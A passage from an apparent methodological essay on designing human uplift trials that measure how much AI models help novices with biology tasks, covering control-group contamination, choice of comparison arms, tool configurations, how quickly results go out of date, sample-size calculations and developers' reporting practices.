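By the same formula, contamination was probably a minor problem in that trial. The measured difference for cell culture was 13.6 points. If all four controls who admitted using AI got its full effect, *a* is about 5% and the corrected difference is 14.4 points. If the seven people with no data also used it, the corrected difference is 15.9 points. Both cases are pessimistic, because two of the four used AI only once. The 95% confidence interval for the measured difference runs from about −2 to 28 points, so the small number of participants created far more uncertainty than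 contamination did, unless many people hid their AI use.

In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, the scores limit how many controls could have had effective help from AI. Controls averaged 0.051 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the AI arm averaged 0.277. Even if people without AI would have scored zero, the controls' average would be fully explained if 18% of them had used AI and scored as well as the AI arm, so the share with that much help can't have been higher. At worst, the true gain was 0.277 rather than the measured 0.226. Very low control scores are good evidence that few controls had effective help.

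### Three comparisons that answer different questions

Suppose a trial lets its control group search normally, and 25% succeed. If the organisers meant to compare AI with an internet free of AI, where 20% would have succeeded, the 25% result is contaminated. If they meant to compare it with the internet people use today, 25% is the correct baseline.

A third option is to give the control group an AI model too, either an older one or one that anyone can get for free. The table extends the invented example with a new system that brings success to 40%.

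| Control group's tools | Control success | Risk ratio | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 20% | 2.0 | How much does AI add to the tools people had before it? |
| Internet as it now is | 25% | 1.6 | How much does the system add to ordinary searching today? |
| Internet and an older or free model | 35% | 1.14 | How much does the system add to AI that people can already get? |

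An internet without AI stays roughly the same over time, so organisers can compare a trial from 2025 with one from 2027 even if search engines improved in between. It also gives the largest difference between the groups, which makes an effect easier to detect with few participants. Both the laboratory and computer-based trials described above used it, and I see no better option for measuring how far AI as a whole has lowered a barrier.

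An AI-free control is unrealistic because almost nobody has internet access without AI, and an attacker will not choose a search engine's "Web" tab to avoid AI answers. A developer who uses this comparison to decide whether to release another model would attribute to that model help that people could already get from existing ones. The control may also put participants at a disadvantage if they normally rely on AI and have lost practice at searching by hand.

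Letting the control group use the internet as it is now solves the realism problem and removes the need to police summaries. However, the group's tools then change whenever Google changes its search page, and they vary between participants because only some search phrasings produce summaries. A small difference between the groups becomes hard to interpret, since the new system might be weak or the search engine might have become good. Organisers also have to decide where ordinary searching ends. If it includes AI Mode, excluding a free chatbot is hard to justify, because nearly half of American adults now use one.

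Comparing a new model with an older or free one comes closest to the decision a developer faces before a release. People who have already downloaded a model would still have it if the new one were not released. This argument is weaker for a commercial model, which its owner could withdraw or restrict. The comparison also requires much larger trials. Detecting the 5-point difference in the table would take about 19 times as many participants as detecting the 20-point one.

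A more serious objection is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose people succeed at a task 20% of the time with the internet alone, and four successive models raise this to 25%, 31%, 38% and 47%. Each model raises the success rate by only about a quarter over the one before, so a developer could call each release a minor change, but together the four models more than double it. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing each model with earlier ones also means that one company's careless release makes every later release by its competitors look safer.

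Comparison with available models is the right one for a release decision, but a fixed comparison is also needed to show the accumulated change. The internet as it now is seems the least useful of the three controls for misuse trials. It changes over time and includes an uncertain amount of AI, so it doesn't cleanly measure either what a new model adds to available ones or the accumulated change.

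The practitioners mostly advised stating which comparison a trial has made. One noted that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so studies of Copilot measure its effect relative to autocomplete rather than to unaided coding. Paskov and colleagues suggest that trials name the technology that AI is displacing and, where possible, share standard sets of control tools for common settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends that researchers state the alternative in the same sentence as the effect.

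A standard for internet-only controls would need to specify whether AI summaries and chat modes were on, how the organisers switched them off, and on what dates. Recording only that a search engine was allowed would not be enough, because a search engine that returned summaries for 18% of queries one year may return them for more than twice that share the next.

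## How quickly a configuration falls behind real products

The AI arm's tools go out of date too. Hong and colleagues finished the Active Site laboratory trial on 22 August 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, 180 days later. In that time, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released models stronger than those in the trial.

A configuration can also be out of date on the first day of a trial if the organisers leave out tools that the public product already has. The best-known early trials had this problem.

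### Early trials without tools

In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, biology experts and students had up to five supervised hours for five written research tasks. Specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

Average accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, and the model did not save time. OpenAI described the result as a mild uplift at most.

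OpenAI switched off Browsing and Advanced Data Analysis for the trial, although paying ChatGPT users had received both during 2023. Advanced Data Analysis could run Python on an uploaded file. An ordinary subscriber therefore had better tools than the experts in the trial. But the experts had a research version of GPT-4, unavailable to subscribers, that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal or, in a few cases, a technical error.

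Giving the model web browsing would probably have changed little. Participants could search for themselves, dangerous material was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, and 98 of the 100 participants finished in time. The value of code execution is harder to judge because OpenAI has kept most of the tasks secret.

RAND published a red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in the same month. People playing attackers planned biological attacks with the internet alone or with the internet and one of two chat models. Compared with the internet-only plans, plans made with one model scored slightly lower and plans made with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI reached a somewhat different conclusion and suggested this might be because its own trial was larger and shorter, tested individuals instead of teams, scored answers differently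 and gave experts a model that did not refuse.

RAND did not name its two models. If one was the model behind ChatGPT, subscribers had browsing and code execution. For any other product, readers can't tell which tools the study left out or how old the model was.

### A pilot with an awkward interface

Custom interfaces can also fall behind public products. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers began with a version of ChatGPT that handled text, voice and video, expecting untrained people would rather see and hear instructions than read them.

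Volunteers mostly resorted to the text. Some found the model's questions distracting, disliked its voice or struggled to point the camera at their work. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues attribute some of these problems to an interface less refined than those of public products.

They then switched to ChatGPT o1, used through typed prompts, and encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode. The red-button errors seemed to stop, though people complained that the long answers slowed them down. The model and the interface changed together, so the pilot doesn't show which had caused the errors.

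The published results come only from this second set-up. Ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. Experts helped people who got stuck, sometimes with their prompts. With so few people and that much help, the results are almost no use for estimating the size of any uplift.

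### How old the results are when they appear

The table uses the paid version of ChatGPT as a yardstick for what the public could buy. Participants did not necessarily have the same tools.

| Trial | When it ran | Published | Delay | ChatGPT's tools at the time | ChatGPT's tools at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated; model version from June 2023 | 31 January 2024 | Under 232 days | Browsing and code execution, both added during 2023 | The same, plus image input and custom assistants |
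| RAND | 2023 | January 2024 | Unknown | Browsing and code execution, both added during 2023 | The same, plus image input and custom assistants |
| Los Alamos | Not stated; probably early 2025 | 15 December 2025 | About 8 months (estimate) | Search, deep research, code execution, file upload, live voice and video | The same, plus an agent |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Around May 2025 | 26 February 2026 | About 8 months (estimate) | Search, deep research, code execution, file upload | The same, plus an agent |
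| Active Site | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 180 days | Search, deep research, code execution, file upload; an agent from 17 July | The same types of tool, with newer models |

Two of the delays are estimates. OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025 and removed o1 from the ordinary ChatGPT menu that April, so the Los Alamos participants probably worked between those dates. They may have continued after April, because OpenAI supplied their access. Claude Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025, about halfway through data collection for the Scale AI trial. The written part lasted two months, so it probably ended in late June. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper the following February.

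A product can improve a lot while its list of tools stays the same. ChatGPT offered nearly the same types of tool in February 2026 as in August 2025, but the models had become better at using them. More specialised products had also appeared. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology system that makes far fewer errors in sequence analysis, a task on which the models had misled many of their participants.

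The gap between a trial's tools and real products keeps growing after publication. Torres reports that by September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all selling product lines for scientists. Anthropic's plan connects to databases of papers and chemical compounds, but only researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions can sign up. It is therefore the wrong comparison for a trial about a lone novice, though it may be the right one for a trial about a trained insider.

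### Freezing the tools or updating them

Organisers can keep the same configuration throughout a trial or add new releases as they come out. Both of the large 2025 biology trials added releases.

In the Active Site trial, participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, with 12 of the 39 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with five left. Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 to the public on 5 August, so participants got it 13 days after its release, even though the trial was meant to stay current.

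Adding a newer model partway through a trial makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose an older model raises success by 10 percentage points and a newer one by 30, and participants have the newer one for the last 31% of sessions. If help counts equally in every session, the trial measures a gain of about 16 points, which matches neither model's effect. If most people are already stuck by the time the new model arrives, the figure will be closer to 10.

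The mix of models also differed between tasks. The RNA task opened at session 23, so participants could use GPT-5 in 12 of its 17 sessions. They could start cell culture and cloning much earlier, and did more of that work with the older models. Differences in model availability may therefore explain some of the variation in results between tasks, although the trial had too few successes to check this.

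Products can also gain features without a new model. On 17 July, three weeks into the trial, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a browser and run code. Hong and colleagues list the models they added but don't say whether participants could use the agent.

In the Scale AI trial, at most about six participants (11%) used Claude Opus 4, so Zhang and colleagues could have missed even a large effect of the model on the results. The low take-up is more informative because it suggests that adding a new release may do little to make a trial more current, since many people keep using the tools they already know.

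There is a reasonable case for updating the models during the trial. Zhang and colleagues wanted to simulate real-world conditions, and a real attacker would switch to a better model when one came out. The treatment is then whatever these companies offered that summer. That definition is clear enough, but nobody can repeat the trial later with the same treatment.

For a two-month trial, I think freezing the configuration is the better choice. It will be at most two months older by the end, a short time compared with a publication delay of six months or more, and readers will know what the organisers tested.

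Freezing a configuration can be difficult, however. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed older models from the ChatGPT menu, then restored some for paying users after complaints. Organisers can avoid this by using a fixed model version through the vendor's API, but then they have to build their own chat window, which may be as awkward as the first one at Los Alamos.

Longer trials could freeze the tools for each participant and update them between groups, so that people who start in January keep the January configuration until they finish and those who start in April get the April one. Each group needs its own controls, because search engines and people's familiarity with AI also change. If an important model comes out partway through, organisers could give it to a random half of the AI arm. The comparison would measure what the new model adds, but with 77 people in the arm, each half would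 have only 38 or 39, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### Trials and release schedules

In a post for METR on lessons from the Active Site trial, Luca Righetti points out that AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A careful trial takes much longer, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

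Righetti doesn't think a trial for every release is feasible, and proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, that test several models together. Companies would still run quick benchmarks on each new model, and would use the trials to judge how far to trust those benchmarks. If a trial found a problem, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released.

This works only if the company can still change the model's safeguards. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't take it back, so trial results that arrive six months after release are too late. Righetti also makes an exception for cases where even a few months of extra risk would be unacceptable.

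Righetti considers skilled staff, rather than money, the main shortage in running these trials. The Active Site trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Once a trial has recruited its participants, letting them use another model adds little to the cost, but measuring that model separately would require another group of people.

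Publishing trials faster would help more than running them more often. Suppose a trial ends every six months and takes 180 days to publish. The newest public result is then 180 days old when it appears and about a year old just before the next one replaces it, or roughly 270 days old on average. Running twice as many trials would cut the average to about 225 days. Publishing within 60 days, still with two trials a year, would cut it to about 150.

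Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Hong and colleagues, for example, had an advisory board assess the risks of publication, and organisers of a trial about misuse should not skip that step. But they could share the main results privately with developers during the review.

Because results arrive late, Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. The filters that now block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts only after seeing a worrying result adds those months to the delay.

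### Ways to bring an old result up to date

The simplest precaution is to record a dated model version. OpenAI reported that its standard model was equivalent to gpt-4-0613, so a later researcher would know which version to request. Hong and colleagues mostly list model families, such as the "Gemini 2.5 series", which can cover several versions.

Recording the model version is mainly useful for a later trial, where one group could use the old model and another the current one. If both groups did better than the original participants, people had probably become better at using AI or the internet had improved. If only the group with the current model did better, the model was the likelier cause. This comparison requires the vendor to keep the old version running, which is a point in favour of open-weight models, since researchers can store their own copies. Researchers can't store a deep research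 product this way, because it depends on the live web and on software the vendor can change.

Short repeat trials can update the results for individual steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Organisers could then repeat only the segments where better tools might matter, such as choosing which pieces of DNA to join. This might take days instead of weeks. Such a repeat can't show how many people would finish the whole task, or what they would learn over two months of practice.

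Repeat trials also have to be large. The Active Site trial found a 14-point gap in cell culture. A second trial of the same size would have to find a gap of about 34 points, for example 55% against 89%, to show a statistically significant change. A change would be easier to detect on the core tasks, because so few people completed them. Righetti gives the example of a future trial that finds an uplift of 15 points. If 6% of controls and 21% of the AI arm finished, a second trial of the same size would be enough to detect the change.

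Researchers can also put the old participants' questions to new models, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they found that advice had improved by 2026. This is inexpensive, but it measures only the change in advice, and only the first question in each conversation can be reused without depending on the old model's answers. After a better first answer, a participant might have asked a different second question or started the lab work immediately. The method also doesn't capture what happens when an agent opens the files itself and the novice no longer has to ask.

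Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest something similar on a larger scale. They would run a few big trials, find the specific points where AI helps or misleads people, and turn those points into tests for every new model, using simulated text, audio and video. That seems the most practical way to keep up with monthly releases. Researchers would still need to check the tests against real people occasionally, because the tests would include only the problems that earlier participants had.

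Forecasts are the quickest way to account for newer products, but also the weakest. After learning that they had overestimated the Active Site results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, about the same as the 2025 control group's success rate. They expected 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because they made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often bad advice had held people back. The survey question also described the same trial with newer models, without mentioning agents or other new tools.

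Forecasts are better for deciding in advance what a result would mean. Parry and colleagues asked how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage would be in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. Before a trial, a developer could use such forecasts to choose which results would trigger stronger safeguards. However, the forecasts are opinions from people who had mostly misjudged the first trial.

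### What old trials can still show

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later comparisons. The control group is the most durable part of that baseline. It showed what novices could do in a laboratory with only the internet, which experts had disagreed about widely before the trial, and later model releases don't change that result.

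Old trials also show where people get stuck, and some of those steps are still difficult. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan complete cloning experiments, the kind of work that most of the Active Site participants failed at. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full laboratory plan, and it failed to solve 14 of the 50 even with ten attempts at each. Many plans were nearly correct but failed because of a mistake that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check. The model rarely lacked basic knowledge.

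This fits the finding that 2026 models give better cloning advice, because Hong and colleagues simplified their cloning task. It also suggests that novices would still struggle with harder versions, because ten attempts help only someone who can recognise which plan is good.

Sticking points can disappear quickly, though. The red-button errors at Los Alamos stopped when the researchers changed the model and the interface, before the main part of the pilot began. Problems with advice, files or interfaces are the most likely to disappear quickly, so an evaluator should recheck them with current products before relying on them. Problems with manual skill will probably last longer, at least until novices can hand the bench work to a robot.

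## Choosing the arms and reporting the configuration

Any configuration soon goes out of date, but organisers can choose one that fits the decision they face. Some trials inform decisions about releasing a product or restricting a tool. Others inform plans for what to do if someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards, and these trials need to show the most help a capable misuser could get from the model.

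| Decision | AI arm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a product | The product as sold, with its normal tools, limits and safeguards | Internet only, or a model people can already get |
| How to prepare for a capable misuser | The best available tools, no safeguards, skilled or trained users | Internet only |
| Whether to restrict one tool | A model with the tool on | The same model and interface with the tool off |

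### Matching the arms to the decision

In a trial of a product as sold, refusals and usage limits should stay in place because real users will face them too. The AI arm should also have only that product. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that people with several models can use one to check another. That may raise their scores, but it makes the result hard to use in a decision about a single model.

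A trial about a capable misuser should remove the safeguards. In the system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement is relevant to decisions about security and how strong the safeguards need to be, but much less relevant to what an ordinary subscriber could do.

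The participants also have to fit the decision. A well-resourced attacker would know how to run an agent, so a novice with an hour's practice is a poor stand-in. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought that participants in a test of maximum capability should get AI training or already know the tools. Training everyone is safer than training only the AI arm, whose participants may learn some biology from the training.

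OpenAI's 2024 trial gave its experts a model that did not refuse requests but had no tools, so their results apply to neither the product nor the worst case.

To measure the effect of one tool, organisers should keep everything else the same, including the interface. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends identical interfaces, with the AI feature disabled for the comparison group, because a better layout can raise scores by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the interface that people would use in real life. A matched interface suits a trial of one tool and the real interface suits a trial of a product, so the recommendations conflict only if one trial has to serve both purposes.

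### Chat-only or full tools

A chat-only arm makes the result easier to explain. Any correct answer the model gives comes from its training or from something the participant typed or pasted. The model can't search the web, so it can't find a leaked answer page, and changes to the web during the trial don't directly affect its answers.

Chat-only access is also simpler to log, since the saved conversation contains everything the AI contributed. It is less hazardous, because the model's output has no effect until a person acts on it.

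The main argument for giving participants full tools is that real users have them. A test without them can make a model look weaker than it is, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. UK AISI says avoiding such underestimates is a main reason to take elicitation seriously, but it describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues, which found that either tool training or agent software alone could raise a model's benchmark scores to rival those of a much larger model.

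A chat-only trial is more informative when it finds a large uplift than when it finds none. A large uplift gives the developer good reason to worry about the full product, since adding tools is unlikely to remove most of that help, but a developer who finds no uplift from chat alone has learned little about the full product. A result close to zero is more reassuring when participants had the full set of tools, though if that trial finds a large uplift, the developer can't tell from it which tool to restrict.

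For a release decision, the AI arm should therefore have all the tools the product has. A chat-only arm is worth adding if the budget allows, but it is a poor substitute for the arm with full tools.

Even "full tools" is an incomplete description, because limits on time and computing also affect the result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, makes this point about a test comparing the model with people on a biological design task. The people could work for up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. The critique estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. This wide range shows how hard it is to compare tokens with hours of human work, so a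 report should state both.

### How many people each comparison needs

The invented example from earlier had success rates of 20% with the internet only, 35% with chat added, and 45% with chat and tools. For two groups of equal size with true success rates *pA* and *pB*, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The square of their sum is 7.85 with unrounded values.

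For chat against chat with tools, the term in square brackets is 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.475. Dividing by the squared gap, 0.10² = 0.01, gives 47.5, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 373 people per arm. The gap matters most because the formula squares it, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Comparison | 80% power, 5% test | 95% power, 5% test | 80% power, 0.5% test |
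|---|---|---|---|
| Internet (20%) and chat with tools (45%) | 52 per arm | 85 per arm | 87 per arm |
| Internet (20%) and chat (35%) | 136 per arm | 224 per arm | 230 per arm |
| Chat (35%) and chat with tools (45%) | 373 per arm | 618 per arm | 633 per arm |

The last two columns follow published advice. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power in misuse trials, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. Either change raises the number of people needed per arm by about two-thirds, and making both would take 942 per arm to compare chat alone with chat plus tools. If a misuse trial can recruit enough people for only one change, higher power seems the better choice, for the reason Vaccaro and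 colleagues give.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. That example suits only tasks that people rarely manage without AI, because a fivefold increase from a base of 20% would mean that everyone succeeds. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take about 77 people per arm at 95% power, although the formula is less accurate when so few people succeed.

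A trial can make all three comparisons with 817 people instead of the 1,119 needed to put 373 in every arm. The two AI arms need 373 each, but 71 people in the internet control arm are then enough to compare it with either AI arm at 80% power. Organisers should name the most important comparison in advance, because running three tests raises the chance of a false positive.

With 77 people per arm, about the size of the Active Site laboratory trial, organisers would have only a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 45%. They could reliably detect only improvements of about 22 percentage points or more, so they could easily miss a moderate benefit from the tools.

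Scoring the work on a scale can reduce the number of participants needed, because pass/fail scoring doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. If tools raised the average score by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), 63 people per arm would be enough. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations, at the low end of what *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for, would require 175 per arm. But a higher score on a plan may not mean that more people could carry it out.

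### Crossing model versions with tools

Organisers who want to test both a newer model and a set of tools can do so with one group of people. They randomly assign each participant to the older or the newer model, and separately to tools on or off. This is a factorial, or crossed, design. Suppose the true success rates are as follows:

| | Tools off | Tools on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 40% | 35% |
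| Newer model | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 35% | 45% | |

The organisers estimate the effect of tools by comparing everyone who had tools with everyone who did not, whichever model they used. They estimate the effect of the newer model by comparing everyone who used it with everyone who used the older one, with or without tools. Each person's result counts in both comparisons. With 187 people in each of the four groups, or 748 in all, the trial has about 80% power to detect a 10-point difference in either comparison. Two separate trials would need 1,492 people in total for the same power. The crossed trial would still need an internet-only group to measure uplift over internet access alone.

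The saving depends on tools helping about equally with both models. Suppose instead that the older model uses tools poorly, so its users succeed 35% of the time with or without them, while tools raise success with the newer model from 35% to 55%. The average gain is still 10 points, but that figure is wrong for both models. Such a difference is quite likely, because developers have been training newer models to use tools.

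Detecting such a difference, called an interaction, takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The calculation subtracts one difference between groups from another, so it combines the random error from all four groups, each of which contains only a quarter of the participants. Detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 3,000 people, and detecting the 20-point one in the example would take about 750.

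Whether tools have the same effect with both models also depends on the scale. In the table above, tools add 10 points with each model, but the risk ratio is 1.33 with the older model and 1.25 with the newer one. Organisers should decide in advance whether to compare effects in points or as ratios.

A crossed design is a good choice when the older model is still in use and both questions matter. If the only decision is about tools on the newest model, giving everyone that model is better.

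### What developers report about their own trials

Anthropic has published some of the best-known company trials. In early 2025, people drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon scored roughly twice as high with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as without it. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4 and reported it among the biological tests in that model's *System card* (2025). The control group averaged 25% of the available marks, compared with 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4, or 2.53 times the control score.

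The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, summarises a trial of Claude. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. Controls had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

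Because of results like these, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons-related misuse. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background. Anthropic called this a precaution, which fits the evidence, since a trial with ten people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations. That may be enough to detect a gap of 38 percentage points, but measuring what a search tool adds would take far more people.

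The Future of Life Institute's summary does not mention any tools. Readers can't tell whether Claude could search, read uploaded papers or run code, so they don't know whether the 2.53 describes a chat model or something closer to the full product. Paskov and colleagues use Anthropic as an example of a company that omits important methods from its published results because of safety concerns. Keeping the rubric and the plans secret makes sense, but disclosing that web search was on would hardly help an attacker.

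A later trial used Claude Mythos Preview for a virology task. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". The summary doesn't make clear whether the 0.68 came from people working with an agent or from an agent working alone, so readers can't tell whether it measures uplift.

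Anthropic's more recent cards rely partly on comparisons between models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reports that Mythos 5.1 beats Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests, such as ExploitBench. Neither comparison involves people using the model.

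A model's name is not enough to identify a configuration. For example, OpenAI (2026) published the system card for GPT-6 Astra and then, on 29 September, added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that use the same model. If researchers report only that participants used "GPT-6 Astra", readers can't tell whether they had a chat window or an always-on agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra handles harmful requests in agent settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the model's response to harmful requests is only one part of what a trial with people would measure.

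There is less public evidence about Google. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials by Google DeepMind as of July 2025. The list also shows none for OpenAI or Meta, although each published one in 2024, so it presumably covers only more recent models. It is now well over a year old and has no information about Gemini 4. For an early Gemini model, Google asked experts to judge the answers to 50 hostile questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. The experts did not use the model to do anything, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift with or without tools.

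Outside evaluators have shown that fuller disclosure is possible. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and published the dates of access, the agent software, the tools for each group of tasks and the number of runs. It also disclosed that OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter. For one agent benchmark, it reported scores both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. These tests did not measure uplift because no novices took part, but a trial report could include most of the same details.

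### What the reporting standards require

A report can earn no, half or full credit on each of STREAM's 28 criteria. To earn half credit on elicitation, a developer must state whether the model had tools and whether it ran inside agent software. For agent tests, the developer must also describe the tools and the computing environment in general terms. Full credit requires more detail, including limits on time or tokens. Other criteria cover the exact model version and the safeguards in place.

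One STREAM criterion covers alternative conditions, such as different levels of tool access. A developer must report those results or say that it ran no such tests, and it can still earn full credit without running any if it explains why. Readers can therefore see whether anyone measured the effect of tools, but STREAM doesn't require the measurement. This is consistent with its purpose of judging reporting rather than the quality of the tests. Developers may also withhold dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them.

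The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, and its scored criteria exclude randomised trials with people, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines* says that STREAM explicitly excludes such trials and overlooks the appendix. In it, McCaslin and colleagues ask trial organisers to report the models, the safeguards, any extra tools or software, the AI training they provided and participants' earlier experience with AI. They also warn that participants may not know a feature exists, such as uploading a photograph of an experiment. A complete report should therefore say whether each tool was turned on and what participants were told about it.

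*Principles and Guidelines* has 33 guidelines, which include registering the plan in advance, fixing the model version and logging whether people used the AI they were given. It gives the example of counting someone as having followed the assigned condition if they used the AI for more than 80% of the tasks. Surprisingly, none of the guidelines specifically covers whether the model could search or run code. A person could meet the 80% standard by using the chat window for every task, yet never trigger a search. Organisers should also track the use of each tool and report how many people used it.

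According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines improves research. Some are also expensive to follow, particularly the stricter statistical threshold. But describing the tools accurately takes little effort, whether the trial is small or large.

Trials that give participants access to agents need to report extra detail. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, notes that agent tests raise further questions about reliability, supporting software and the closed environments in which agents run, and refers readers to other guidance for the answers. A trial with human participants should also record the agents' permissions and the rules for running them overnight.

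The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to specifying which tools developers should test. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

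The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets two minimum requirements for how developers get the best performance out of a model in a test. They must match what relevant misusers could achieve, and also match the expected use of the model, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes products the developer is planning or considering. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model.

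Under these rules, a developer that plans to sell a model with search and code execution would struggle to defend a chat-only test as its main evidence. The Code does not require an experiment that isolates each tool, so a developer could test the full product once and comply without learning how much any tool contributed.

The Code also has a weak point when a model's tools change but the model does not. A developer can skip independent outside testing if a model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. The comparison covers the two models' benchmark scores, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, but doesn't directly cover "affordances", the Code's term for features such as tool access. Two other conditions should catch most cases, because the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario and have no other reason to think the risk has grown. Naming tool access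 in the comparison would be simpler.

Time is another difficulty. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but an eight-week laboratory trial takes about twice that, not counting data analysis.

Developers vary in how much of this they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code's requirements. It credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results from five attempts in some biological tests. These details are useful for a model working alone, but a trial with people also needs a record of what each person could do.

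### An example configuration record

The record below describes an invented trial that measures how much two tools add to a chat model on a harmless task. The group sizes come from the calculation above. The last entry follows a template from *Principles and Guidelines* that combines the participants, the AI access, the effect, the comparison and the period in one statement.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
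| Main question | How much do model search and code execution, offered together, add to chat? |
| Task | Find and correct planted errors in a set of harmless laboratory data files within five hours; pass or fail against a hidden answer key |
| Participants | 817 adults with no biology training beyond school |
| Arms | Internet only, 71; internet and chat, 373; internet and chat with tools, 373 |
| Dates | 5 October to 13 November 2026 |
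| Model | "Model A", version of 14 September 2026, in both AI arms; no changes during the trial |
| Model search | Off in the chat arm; on in the tools arm, with access to the live web |
| File upload | On in both AI arms; programs can open the files only in the tools arm |
| Code execution | Off in the chat arm; on in the tools arm, with Python, no internet connection and a limit of 10 minutes per run |
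| Agent mode | Off in both AI arms |
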